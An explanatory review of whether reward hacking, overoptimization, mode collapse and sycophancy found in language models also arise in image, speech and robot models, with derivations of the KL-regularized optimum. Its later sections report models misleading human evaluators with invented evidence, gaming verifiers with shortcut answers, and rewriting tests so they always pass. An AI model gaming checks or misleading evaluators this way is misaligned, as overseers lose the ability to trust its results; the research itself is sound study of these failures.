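# Whether alignment failures found in one modality transfer to other modalities

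## What does it mean for a failure to transfer between modalities?

Developers first train a generative AI model to imitate a large body of text, pictures, recordings or robot demonstrations. They then fine-tune it, often by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. This fine-tuning makes models more useful, but it also makes them misbehave in characteristic ways. Most of what researchers know about this misbehavior comes from language models, but systems that produce images, video, speech, music and robot movements now go through similar training. Each kind of data a model takes in or produces (text, images, video, audio or robot actions) is called a modality, and whether the findings about language models hold for these other systems is a question about transfer between modalities.

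In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) rewarded a Korean text-to-speech model for speech that a recognizer could transcribe with few errors, and the voice became nearly monotone. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) rewarded an image generator with a score that predicts which pictures people prefer, and its pictures became over-saturated. In both cases the score improved while something people care about got worse. That similarity is weak evidence of a common failure, because the two cases may share only that description. If they share a mechanism, knowing one should help a developer predict which outputs of the other will go wrong, how soon, and which remedies would work.

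### Fine-tuning against a reward

Given a prompt $x$, a generative model assigns a probability to every possible output $y$ and samples one. Researchers call this distribution a policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, whether the model is a chatbot or a robot controller. The base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, is the model's policy before the fine-tuning in question.

Fine-tuning needs a score for each output, and asking a person to score every one costs too much. Chatbot developers usually use a reward model instead. People compare pairs of outputs, and a separate model learns to give scores that reproduce their choices. In the common Bradley-Terry form, the probability that a person prefers output $y$ to $y'$ for a prompt $x$ is $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%,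 and if $y$ scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. Other rewards come from tools built for another purpose, such as a speech recognizer or an object detector, or from rules about format.

The proxy reward is the score that training raises, whatever its source. The gold reward is the measure that stands for what the developers wanted, and training does not use it. Gold rewards vary widely in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained mostly much smaller ones to imitate it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a large vision-language model as the judge. In a robot simulator, software can check directly whether a drawer opened. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found that the large reward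 model it used as the true reward for a language model could itself be exploited under enough pressure. Comparing modalities therefore also means comparing gold rewards that are not equally trustworthy.

Developers commonly optimize in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning the model produces outputs, the reward scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that better-scoring outputs become more probable, over and over. To keep the model from drifting into nonsense, developers often subtract a penalty for leaving the base policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as

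$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta^{-1}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}),$$

which has an exact solution in closed form. KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the trained policy, of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x))$. It is zero when the two policies agree. A policy that drops half of the base policy's probability mass and keeps the rest in the old proportions has a KL divergence of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The parameter $\beta$ sets the optimization pressure: the larger it is, the less a departure from the base policy costs.

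Best-of-N selection samples $N$ outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's parameters. A larger $N$ applies more optimization pressure. The KL divergence from the base policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 0.19 for two samples and 5.9 for a thousand. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same stage of optimization. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare optimization across methods, though it works reasonably well across runs of the same method.

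### How different models produce outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, each conditional on the ones before. The Korean speech model does the same, but its tokens stand for sound, and a decoder turns them into a waveform. Diffusion and flow models, which are common for images, start from random noise and remove it step by step. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes how reinforcement learning treats this process as a chain of decisions. At each step the model receives the prompt and the current noisy image, and its "action" is a slightly cleaner image. It receives a reward only when the image is complete.

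A robot policy takes in camera images, outputs a short run of movements, and then receives new images that depend on those movements. This feedback loop can magnify small changes. In a glucose-monitoring simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues ran, a policy that tended to give only slightly less insulin than the base policy drove the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A chatbot that answers a single prompt receives no later inputs that depend on its answer, so errors can't build up this way.

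A model's output modality does not determine how the model generates that output. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained robots whose policies generate movements by removing noise, as many image generators do. The multimodal models Chameleon and Emu3, described in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026), generate images as tokens, as a language model does with text. An apparent difference between text and images may therefore come from the difference between generating tokens and removing noise.

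### Four failures

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal or that harm it. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, a vision-language model rewarded only for the structure of its answers began refusing harmless questions about pictures.

Overoptimization is the stage of training or selection where the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. For example, a chatbot's reward-model score keeps rising after its answers have started to get worse.

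Mode collapse, or diversity collapse, is a loss of variety in a model's outputs. One symptom in text is repeated use of the same character name. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma models often name characters "Elara".

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated or implied view despite evidence against it, as when a model confirms a wrong calculation because the user seems sure of it.

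The four overlap. Sycophancy can itself be a form of reward hacking, if the reward model learned to favor agreement from its human raters' judgments. Mode collapse is somewhat different because each output may be good on its own. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a policy that settles on a few high-reward responses and suppresses others that are equally valid, and a gold reward that grades outputs one at a time will not detect this. Variety also has to be measured against a reference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses "collapse" to mean that outputs resemble one another more than the target texts do, and reports that some fine-tuned models instead vary too much.

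Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy by averaging $A(x,y)$ over prompts that convey a false belief, where $A(x,y)$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the answer endorses that belief. They intend to exclude plain incompetence, which matters when the evidence is a picture because a model that cannot read a chart may agree with the user out of ignorance. A careful test would also ask the question without stating an opinion.

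### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term its first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy can expect under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

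If $J_1$ is the proxy and $J_2$ is the true reward, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no change of plan that raises the proxy reward lowers the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning just the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

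The definition concerns what could happen and assumes nothing about the path training takes. It is also very strict. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the set of policies includes all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant or the two rank all policies identically. Practically every proxy in every modality is therefore hackable, so finding hackable rewards in both speech and images is no evidence of a shared mechanism.

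Laidlaw et al. called this too restrictive and proposed a definition that can be tested on a training run. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behavior, and hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. He et al. use the same threshold for images. Hong et al. use the term more loosely, for high scores accompanied by poor performance on the true goal.

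The choice of definition can change whether a behavior counts as reward hacking. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a robot policy to open the middle one of several drawers, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and the rate at which it opened a wrong drawer rose by 10.9. If success is the true reward, the new policy did better than the base policy, so this was not hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. Under the broader definition, hacking means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, so opening the wrong drawers counts. The broader definition is better for comparing modalities because it includes a harm that an average hides, but it depends more on someone's judgment of what the goal was.

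Writers on language models also use "reward hacking" for cheating that may involve no flawed reward. The LessWrong essay *confusion around the term reward hacking* separates "misspecified-reward exploitation", in which training reinforces unwanted behavior because it scores well, from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task set in its prompt. Training on documents about reward hacking, for example, can induce task gaming. Over-saturated images from an image model are comparable to misspecified-reward exploitation in a language model, so a chatbot's cheating in deployment is the same kind of failure only if someone has traced it to the exploitation of a training reward.

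### Recurrence and carry-over

"Transfer" can mean either recurrence or carry-over. In recurrence, the same kind of failure arises in separately trained systems of different modalities. A speech model's monotone voice and an image model's garish pictures may be an example. Because nothing passes between the systems, recurrence is evidence about how general the failure's causes are. In carry-over, a failure trained into one modality of a multimodal model appears in another modality of the same model, which is evidence about how much the model's parts share. Either can occur without the other. Reward hacking might arise separately in every modality without spreading within any model, and a failure might spread within a model to a modality where no reward would have produced it.

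Researchers who claim that a failure transfers should also specify whether the input or the output modality changed. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned a small vision-language model on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, both with and without images. Its output was always text, so the result shows transfer between input modalities but not whether such a model would also produce harmful images or speech.

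Transfer between output modalities looks harder, judging by experiments on factual knowledge in unified multimodal models, which both interpret and generate images. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) reports that edits to such models' knowledge took hold in up to about 92% of text answers, while the best accuracy in directly generated images was 18.5%. It links the gap to a partial mismatch between the edited text representations and the pathway that steers image generation. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning on understanding left generation nearly unchanged. A disposition such as sycophancy is broader than a single fact and may spread where a fact does not, so these results are only a reason to be cautious about assuming that alignment failures transfer.

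### Four tests of a shared mechanism

Researchers can test for carry-over by comparing the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. Recurrence has no such control, so showing it requires more evidence than similar symptoms. Four tests can help provide that evidence.

One test is whether the failures have the same kind of cause. The reward for the Korean voice had no term for pitch or phrasing, so training degraded both. The preference score for images favored vivid color, so training produced too much of it. Omitting a quality and overweighting one are different faults, so the two cases share a cause only under a broad description. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers such a description, in which training reduces complex human goals to a simple score and then optimizes hard for it. Almost any failure of a proxy fits that description,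 so the test is useful only when the cause is specific.

Another question is whether the failures respond in the same way to more optimization pressure. In language, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward rose and then fell as they optimized harder against the proxy. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, the gold reward would have kept rising with the proxy, only more slowly. But many other kinds of error could make it fall, so similar curves in two modalities are weak evidence for a common mechanism. Differently shaped curves are better evidence against one, provided the gold measures are comparable.

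A stricter test of transfer is whether a prediction made in one modality holds in another. Shapira and colleagues used the closed-form solution to derive a condition for sycophancy in text. Under weak pressure, agreement with a false belief becomes more common if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Luo and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a robot that stacks cubes. Before any fine-tuning, they used the base policy's own attempts to predict in which of three arrangements the reward model would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often. Training raised the share of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance noticed afterwards because the prediction could easily have failed.

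The last test is whether the same fix works in both modalities. A broad fix is weaker evidence of a shared cause than a narrow one. Laidlaw and colleagues reduced reward hacking in a language model and in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing by penalizing departures from the base policy. That penalty restrains any failure that lies far from the base policy, whatever its cause. Luo and colleagues targeted a specific cause. They re-rendered each robot video with every object the instruction didn't name returned to its starting place, so that moving the wrong object earned no reward, and the failure stopped growing. A similar fix for sycophancy might be to delete the user's opinion from the prompt before the reward model scores the answer. If that also worked, it would suggest that both failures come from rewarding something the task never asked for.

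## Why might the same failures appear in every modality?

A short mathematical argument suggests that the same failures should appear in every modality. It derives the policy that best meets the penalized training goal given above, and the derivation is the same whether an output is a paragraph, a picture or a sequence of movements. Shapira and colleagues use the argument to explain sycophancy in chatbots, but their appendix allows outputs from any space and gives continuous actions as one example.

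### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Training should find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta^{-1}\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)},$$

with probabilities that sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the standard device for maximizing under a constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

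$$r(y) - \beta^{-1}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Rearranging gives $\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y) + \beta r(y)$ plus a constant that is the same for every output. Exponentiating, and dividing by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

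So the new probability of an output is its base probability times $e^{\beta r(y)}$, rescaled. (Many papers write $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, which is the inverse of the $\beta$ used here.)

A zero derivative alone does not prove that this policy is optimal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves it by rewriting the training goal as $\beta^{-1}\left[\log Z(\beta) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)\right]$. The term $\log Z(\beta)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi_\beta$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi_\beta$ is the unique optimum.

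*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. On this reading, the rarer a failure is under the base policy, the larger the reward advantage it needs to become dominant. An output that starts out a million times less probable than another becomes equally probable when its reward is about $14/\beta$ higher.

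### When a behavior becomes more common

Let $g(y)$ measure any behavior of interest. For example, $g$ could be 1 if a picture is over-saturated and 0 if it is not. The average of $g$ under the new policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z(\beta)$, where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}$ is the average over the base policy's outputs. Because $Z(\beta)$ is itself $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]$, subtracting the old average of $g$ leaves a covariance. This is Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues:

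$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z(\beta)}.$$

$Z(\beta)$ is positive, so a behavior becomes more common exactly when it covaries with the exponentiated reward among the base policy's own outputs.

A reward can change a behavior without measuring it. Under the theorem, a reward with no term for pitch could flatten the Korean voice, but only if the recognizer tended to transcribe the base model's flatter samples better. If it didn't, something outside the idealized argument flattened the voice. Anyone with the base model and the recognizer could check whether flatter samples were transcribed better.

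For a behavior that is either present or absent, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(\beta)},$$

where $p$ is the base probability of the behavior and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over outputs with and without it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the base policy almost never shows the behavior. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy confident in its own knowledge barely becomes more sycophantic. That protection weakens as training pushes harder, though, because the gap between $m_1$ and $m_0$ can grow exponentially with $\beta$ while $p(1-p)$ stays fixed.

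When the pressure is weak, $\beta$ is small and $e^{\beta r}$ is roughly $1 + \beta r$, so the change in the behavior is roughly $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g, r)$. For a behavior that is either present or absent, this means comparing the average rewards of outputs with and without it, which is the test Luo and colleagues applied to the stacking robot.

Comparing averages can mislead when the pressure is strong. Shapira and colleagues construct a counterexample, illustrated here with specific numbers. Every answer that endorses the user's false belief scores 1. Among answers that correct it, 10% score 3 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.3. Weak pressure therefore makes endorsement more common. But exponentiation gives extra weight to the few corrections that score 3, so once $\beta$ passes about 0.93, endorsement is rarer than in the base policy. In this case the reversal reduces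 failures. If the two groups' scores were swapped, strong pressure would make failures more common despite their lower average score, because a few of them would score 3.

Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher than $y$. If there are no ties, a given sample wins when the other $N-1$ samples all score lower, which has probability $U(y)^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ samples could be the winner, so selection multiplies the base probability of $y$ by $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$, and

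$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right).$$

This result holds exactly in practice, because best-of-N involves no training that could fall short of an optimum. It also depends only on how the reward ranks outputs, so doubling every reward leaves best-of-N unchanged, whereas in the exponential formula it has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

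### An example with three outcomes

Suppose a base policy succeeds 20% of the time, produces a plausible failure 15% of the time and fails plainly the other 65%. The outputs could be solutions to a math problem, where a plausible failure is a fluent proof with a false step, or pictures generated from a request for five cats, where a plausible failure is an attractive picture of six. The reward model scores a success 0.8 and a plain failure 0.1. The table shows the results of the exponential formula when a plausible failure scores slightly less than a success and when it scores slightly more.

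| Reward for a plausible failure | $\beta$ | Success | Plausible failure | Plain failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either | 0 (base policy) | 20% | 15% | 65% |
| 0.70 | 2 | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| 0.70 | 20 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 2 | 38% | 32% | 30% |
| 0.85 | 20 | 33% | 67% | 0% |

When plausible failures receive a reward of 0.70, the reward model ranks all three outcomes correctly, but moderate pressure still raises the share of plausible failures from 15% to 25%. Their reward is far above the base policy's average of 0.33, so both they and successes replace plain failures. A developer who tracked only the success rate would see it double and might not notice the increase in plausible failures.

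A lemma in Shapira and colleagues' appendix shows that the rate at which a behavior changes with the pressure $\beta$ is its covariance with the reward under the *current* policy, $\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(g, r)$. An outcome therefore becomes more common as long as its reward is above the current policy's average, which rises with $\beta$. At $\beta$ of about 4.2, the average passes 0.70, the reward for plausible failures. These failures peak there at about 30%, then decline as successes replace them.

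If the reward for a plausible failure is raised to 0.85, the success rate now peaks at about 49% near $\beta = 5.5$, where the average reward passes 0.80, and then falls. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in language models. The success rate returns to its original 20% at a $\beta$ of about 33, and only past that point would the policy count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Best-of-N follows the same pattern, with a success rate of 20% for one sample, 34% for four and 7% for sixteen.

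The lemma also gives a general condition for overoptimization. If $g$ is the gold reward, it starts to fall when it becomes negatively correlated with the proxy among the policy's current outputs. This can happen even if the two are well correlated on the base policy's outputs, because training removes the plainly bad outputs that made the correlation high. In the example, once the plain failures are gone, the remaining outputs differ only in the respect that the reward model misjudges.

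### Why variety shrinks

The same formula predicts a loss of variety. For any two outputs,

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_\beta(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y')}\; e^{\beta\,(r(y) - r(y'))}.$$

Small differences in reward thus become large differences in probability. In the example, one outcome has 91% of the probability at $\beta = 20$ when the plausible failure scores 0.70. Variety increases at first, though, because the base policy produced mostly plain failures. At $\beta = 2$ the three outcomes are more evenly spread, and entropy, a standard measure of spread, rises from 0.89 to 1.08. It then falls to 0.31 at $\beta = 20$. A study that measures variety only once, under light pressure, could report an increase.

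The loss also occurs among good outputs. If the reward model scores two equally good and initially equally likely outputs 0.80 and 0.78, the higher-scoring one becomes 1.04 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 2$, and about 1.5 times as likely at $\beta = 20$. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) mentions a penalty weight of 0.001 as an example of low regularization. That corresponds to $\beta = 1000$, where the ratio is nearly 500 million. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore argue that collapse is often the optimal solution to the training objective, and that a better optimizer would only get closer to it.

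When two outputs have the same reward, as often happens if a checker marks answers right or wrong, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base policy. A correct but unusual solution therefore stays unusual however large $\beta$ becomes. Dymetman shows that the ideal optimum in this case approaches the base policy with the wrong answers filtered out, so it does not collapse any further.

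Diversity collapse is the failure one would most expect to recur across modalities, because it requires less than the others do. It needs only unequal scores and enough optimization pressure, whereas reward hacking needs a flaw in the reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a reward that perfectly captured human preferences would lead to collapse if training maximized it without a penalty, because all the probability would go to the highest-scoring output.

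### Where modalities can differ

The argument depends on a fixed reward and an optimizer that reaches the optimum. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between two training problems, a bad target distribution and a bad approximation of the target. The reward and the base policy determine the target, and both can differ between modalities.

The formula describes how a given flaw in a reward grows, but does not predict which flaw the reward will have. Standard tests of a reward model are of limited help in finding it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) shows that low error in a learned reward does not guarantee low regret, which is the true reward lost by following the learned reward instead of acting optimally. Luo and colleagues cite this result in their work on robots. The exponential formula shows one way that low error can coexist with high regret.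 Suppose a reward model correctly scores almost every output at 0.5, but gives a score of 1 to a worthless kind of output that the base policy produces once in 10,000 tries. Its average error on the base policy's outputs is 0.0001. At $\beta = 2$ the worthless outputs remain negligible. At $\beta = 20$ they make up 69% of the policy's outputs, and the average true reward has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.16. A test set of a few thousand samples from the base policy could easily contain none of the worthless outputs.

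The base policy matters as much as the reward. In the three-outcome example, suppose plausible failures score 0.85 but are only 1% of the base policy's outputs, and plain failures are correspondingly more common. At $\beta = 20$, the success rate is then 88% instead of 33%. The same reward flaw could therefore do severe damage to an image model and almost none to a speech model, if the image model often produces outputs that exploit the flaw and the speech model rarely does.

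For the same reason, a given $\beta$ can exert different pressure in two modalities. Dymetman calculates this for a reward of 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one. To reach 90% valid outputs, $\beta$ has to be about 4.4 if 10% of the base policy's outputs are valid, but only 2.2 if half are.

The reward may also change during training. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe how policies and their evaluators can adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots. The formula still applies to each version of the reward separately, but it doesn't describe how one version leads to the next. They also argue that policies move into an evaluator's blind spots because high scores are easier to obtain there. The ideal optimum doesn't depend on how hard high scores are to obtain. If a valid proof and a fabricated one earn the same score, the formula multiplies their probabilities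 by the same factor, but a real optimizer may find the fabricated one sooner and stay with it.

Real optimizers miss the optimum in other ways too. Dymetman shows one in a toy model of three-token sequences, where a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token by looking only at the one before it, so it cannot represent the ideal solution, which spreads probability over nine valid sequences. At $\beta = 10$, training puts 97% of the probability on a single sequence. A policy that can represent the ideal solution also collapses under strong pressure, because of the path training takes. Variety among correct answers, which survives at the optimum under right-or-wrong rewards, can therefore be lost in practice.

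Some departures from the exponential formula come from the training algorithm. GRPO, which developers used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scores each output relative to a group of others sampled for the same prompt. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, found that the policies it settles on do not follow the formula, although Dymetman treats GRPO as optimizing the standard goal. GRPO still raises the probability of outputs that beat their group, but by a different function of the reward. In groups of two, it uses only which output scored higher, not the margin. The formula's exact numbers are therefore unreliable for GRPO, though the general direction of change should often be the same. Researchers also use GRPO on robots, as Luo and colleagues did in some of their runs, so a difference between a text study and a robot study may be due to the choice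 of algorithm.

Other departures depend on how the model generates its outputs. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) proves that a broad family of diffusion and flow models must be fine-tuned with a particular "memoryless" noise schedule to sample from the reweighted distribution under any schedule used afterwards. This schedule adds enough noise during generation to make the finished sample independent of the noise it started from. Without it, the starting noise can bias the result. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) adds that the schedule injects very large noise in the early steps, which implementations have to clip, and that it may weaken learning from the reward. A model that writes one token at a time has no starting noise to bias its output.

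Finally, the formula can only reweight what the base policy already does, so an output with a base probability of zero stays at zero. Luo and colleagues call the formula a first-order description of full fine-tuning on robots, because training also creates new behavior. In addition, a robot's policy controls its movements but not how objects respond to them. If those responses are partly random, there may be no policy that produces the reweighted distribution over whole attempts. The formula is most trustworthy early in training, when the policy still mostly chooses among things the base policy could do.

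## How do language models exploit their rewards?

Researchers have to find a reward's flaws by experiment, and they have done most of that work on language models. The flaws depend on where the reward comes from. A learned reward, such as a reward model trained on human comparisons, gives high scores to answers that resemble the ones people liked. An automatic check, such as a set of tests for a computer program, gives the full score to anything that passes. Developers use both kinds of reward in other modalities too.

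### Exploiting a learned judge

The best-known exploit is writing longer answers. When people compare two answers, the longer one is often fuller and better, so a reward model can predict many of their choices from length alone. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions fit the same comparisons. Some of those functions reward length for its own sake. If the reward model learns one of them, the base policy's longer samples score higher on average, and training makes long answers more common, even after the extra words stop adding anything.

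In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Its average response grew from 142 tokens to 341, while the overlap with reference summaries rose only from 22.8 to 24.1 on a 100-point scale. With a KL penalty, responses still grew to 261 tokens.

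Newer reward models often prefer shorter answers to longer ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models on school math problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a correct answer padded to nearly three times the length. A judge that cared only about correctness would prefer the correct answer equally often in both versions. The oldest reward model picked the correct answer far more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did worse on the padded version and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. So even within text, a developer who knows that reward models have a length bias can't infer whether a particular model favors long or short answers.

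A preference for confident wording was a more consistent weakness. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding that hedge to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with human raters and found the largest disagreements over vagueness and jargon, where the models' preference rates differed from the raters' by more than 50%. The difference was about 15% for structured formatting. Reward models also overrated agreement with the user.

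Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for every token. As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Runs without the penalty showed neither change, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues favor the explanation that hedging takes words, so a model penalized for length drops the hedges, which the reward model already scored lower. The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence for this than the rise in confidence, because shorter answers also leave less room for working out the facts.

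### Persuading people

If people share the reward model's weaknesses, a policy that exploits those weaknesses may also fool them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained a model to answer two-option questions about long stories and argue for its choice, then gave 35 paid evaluators three minutes per question to decide whether it was right. Training against a general reward model raised the evaluators' approval rate by 9.4 percentage points but hardly improved accuracy. With a reward model built for the task, training raised the share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted from 41% to 65%. The trained model cherry-picked or invented evidence from the stories. In a parallel programming experiment, it wrote less readable programs that passed the evaluators' own simple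 tests but still contained errors.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became prominent evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on it and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training setup had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded good. When the researchers gave the full stories to both the model being trained and the reward model, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

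Chandna and colleagues' study does not settle the matter, partly because they re-ran only one of the three setups and used no human evaluators. When they restored the missing story text but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the proxy reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation. They also accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But their result supports a narrower reading of the original finding, that a policy learns to be persuasive when neither it nor its judge has the evidence needed to be right. Researchers can easily look for that condition in other modalities.

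### Exploiting an automatic check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program decides whether an answer is correct. This removes the biases of a learned judge, but the program checks only part of what the developers want. Suppose a model must write a function that sorts any list, and the only test is whether it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. A function that always returns 1, 2, 3 passes and earns the same reward as one that really sorts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes the same weakness in verifiers that run only the tests a model can see, or that accept whatever the submitted code prints.

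Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied reward exploitation with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, labels each as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A simple verifier checks whether the proposed rule gives the right label to every train listed. A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name, without explaining the labels. To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, because renaming breaks a list of names but not a real rule.

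On 1,000 puzzles, OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano produced 368 of these shortcuts and the full GPT-5 produced 4. Older OpenAI models, which the researchers presume had no RLVR training, produced none. However, two open models that did have RLVR training, Olmo-3 7B and 32B, also produced none, which weakens the comparison. Olmo-3.1, which had more of the same training, produced 13. Helff and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one against the simple verifier and one against the verifier that renames the trains. With the simple verifier, the two scores separated after about 250 training steps, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

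*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives models access to the test that determines their reward. The task is to combine a set of numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model receives the problem in one file and the test in another, and can edit both. The proxy reward is whether the test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is whether the expression solves the original problem.

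Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned models that had not learned to cheat on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, o4-mini. They had kept every example that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated. After subsequent reinforcement learning, one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated in 96% of its answers, nearly always by rewriting the test so that it always passed. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, cheating stayed near zero. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even when the cheating examples were included.

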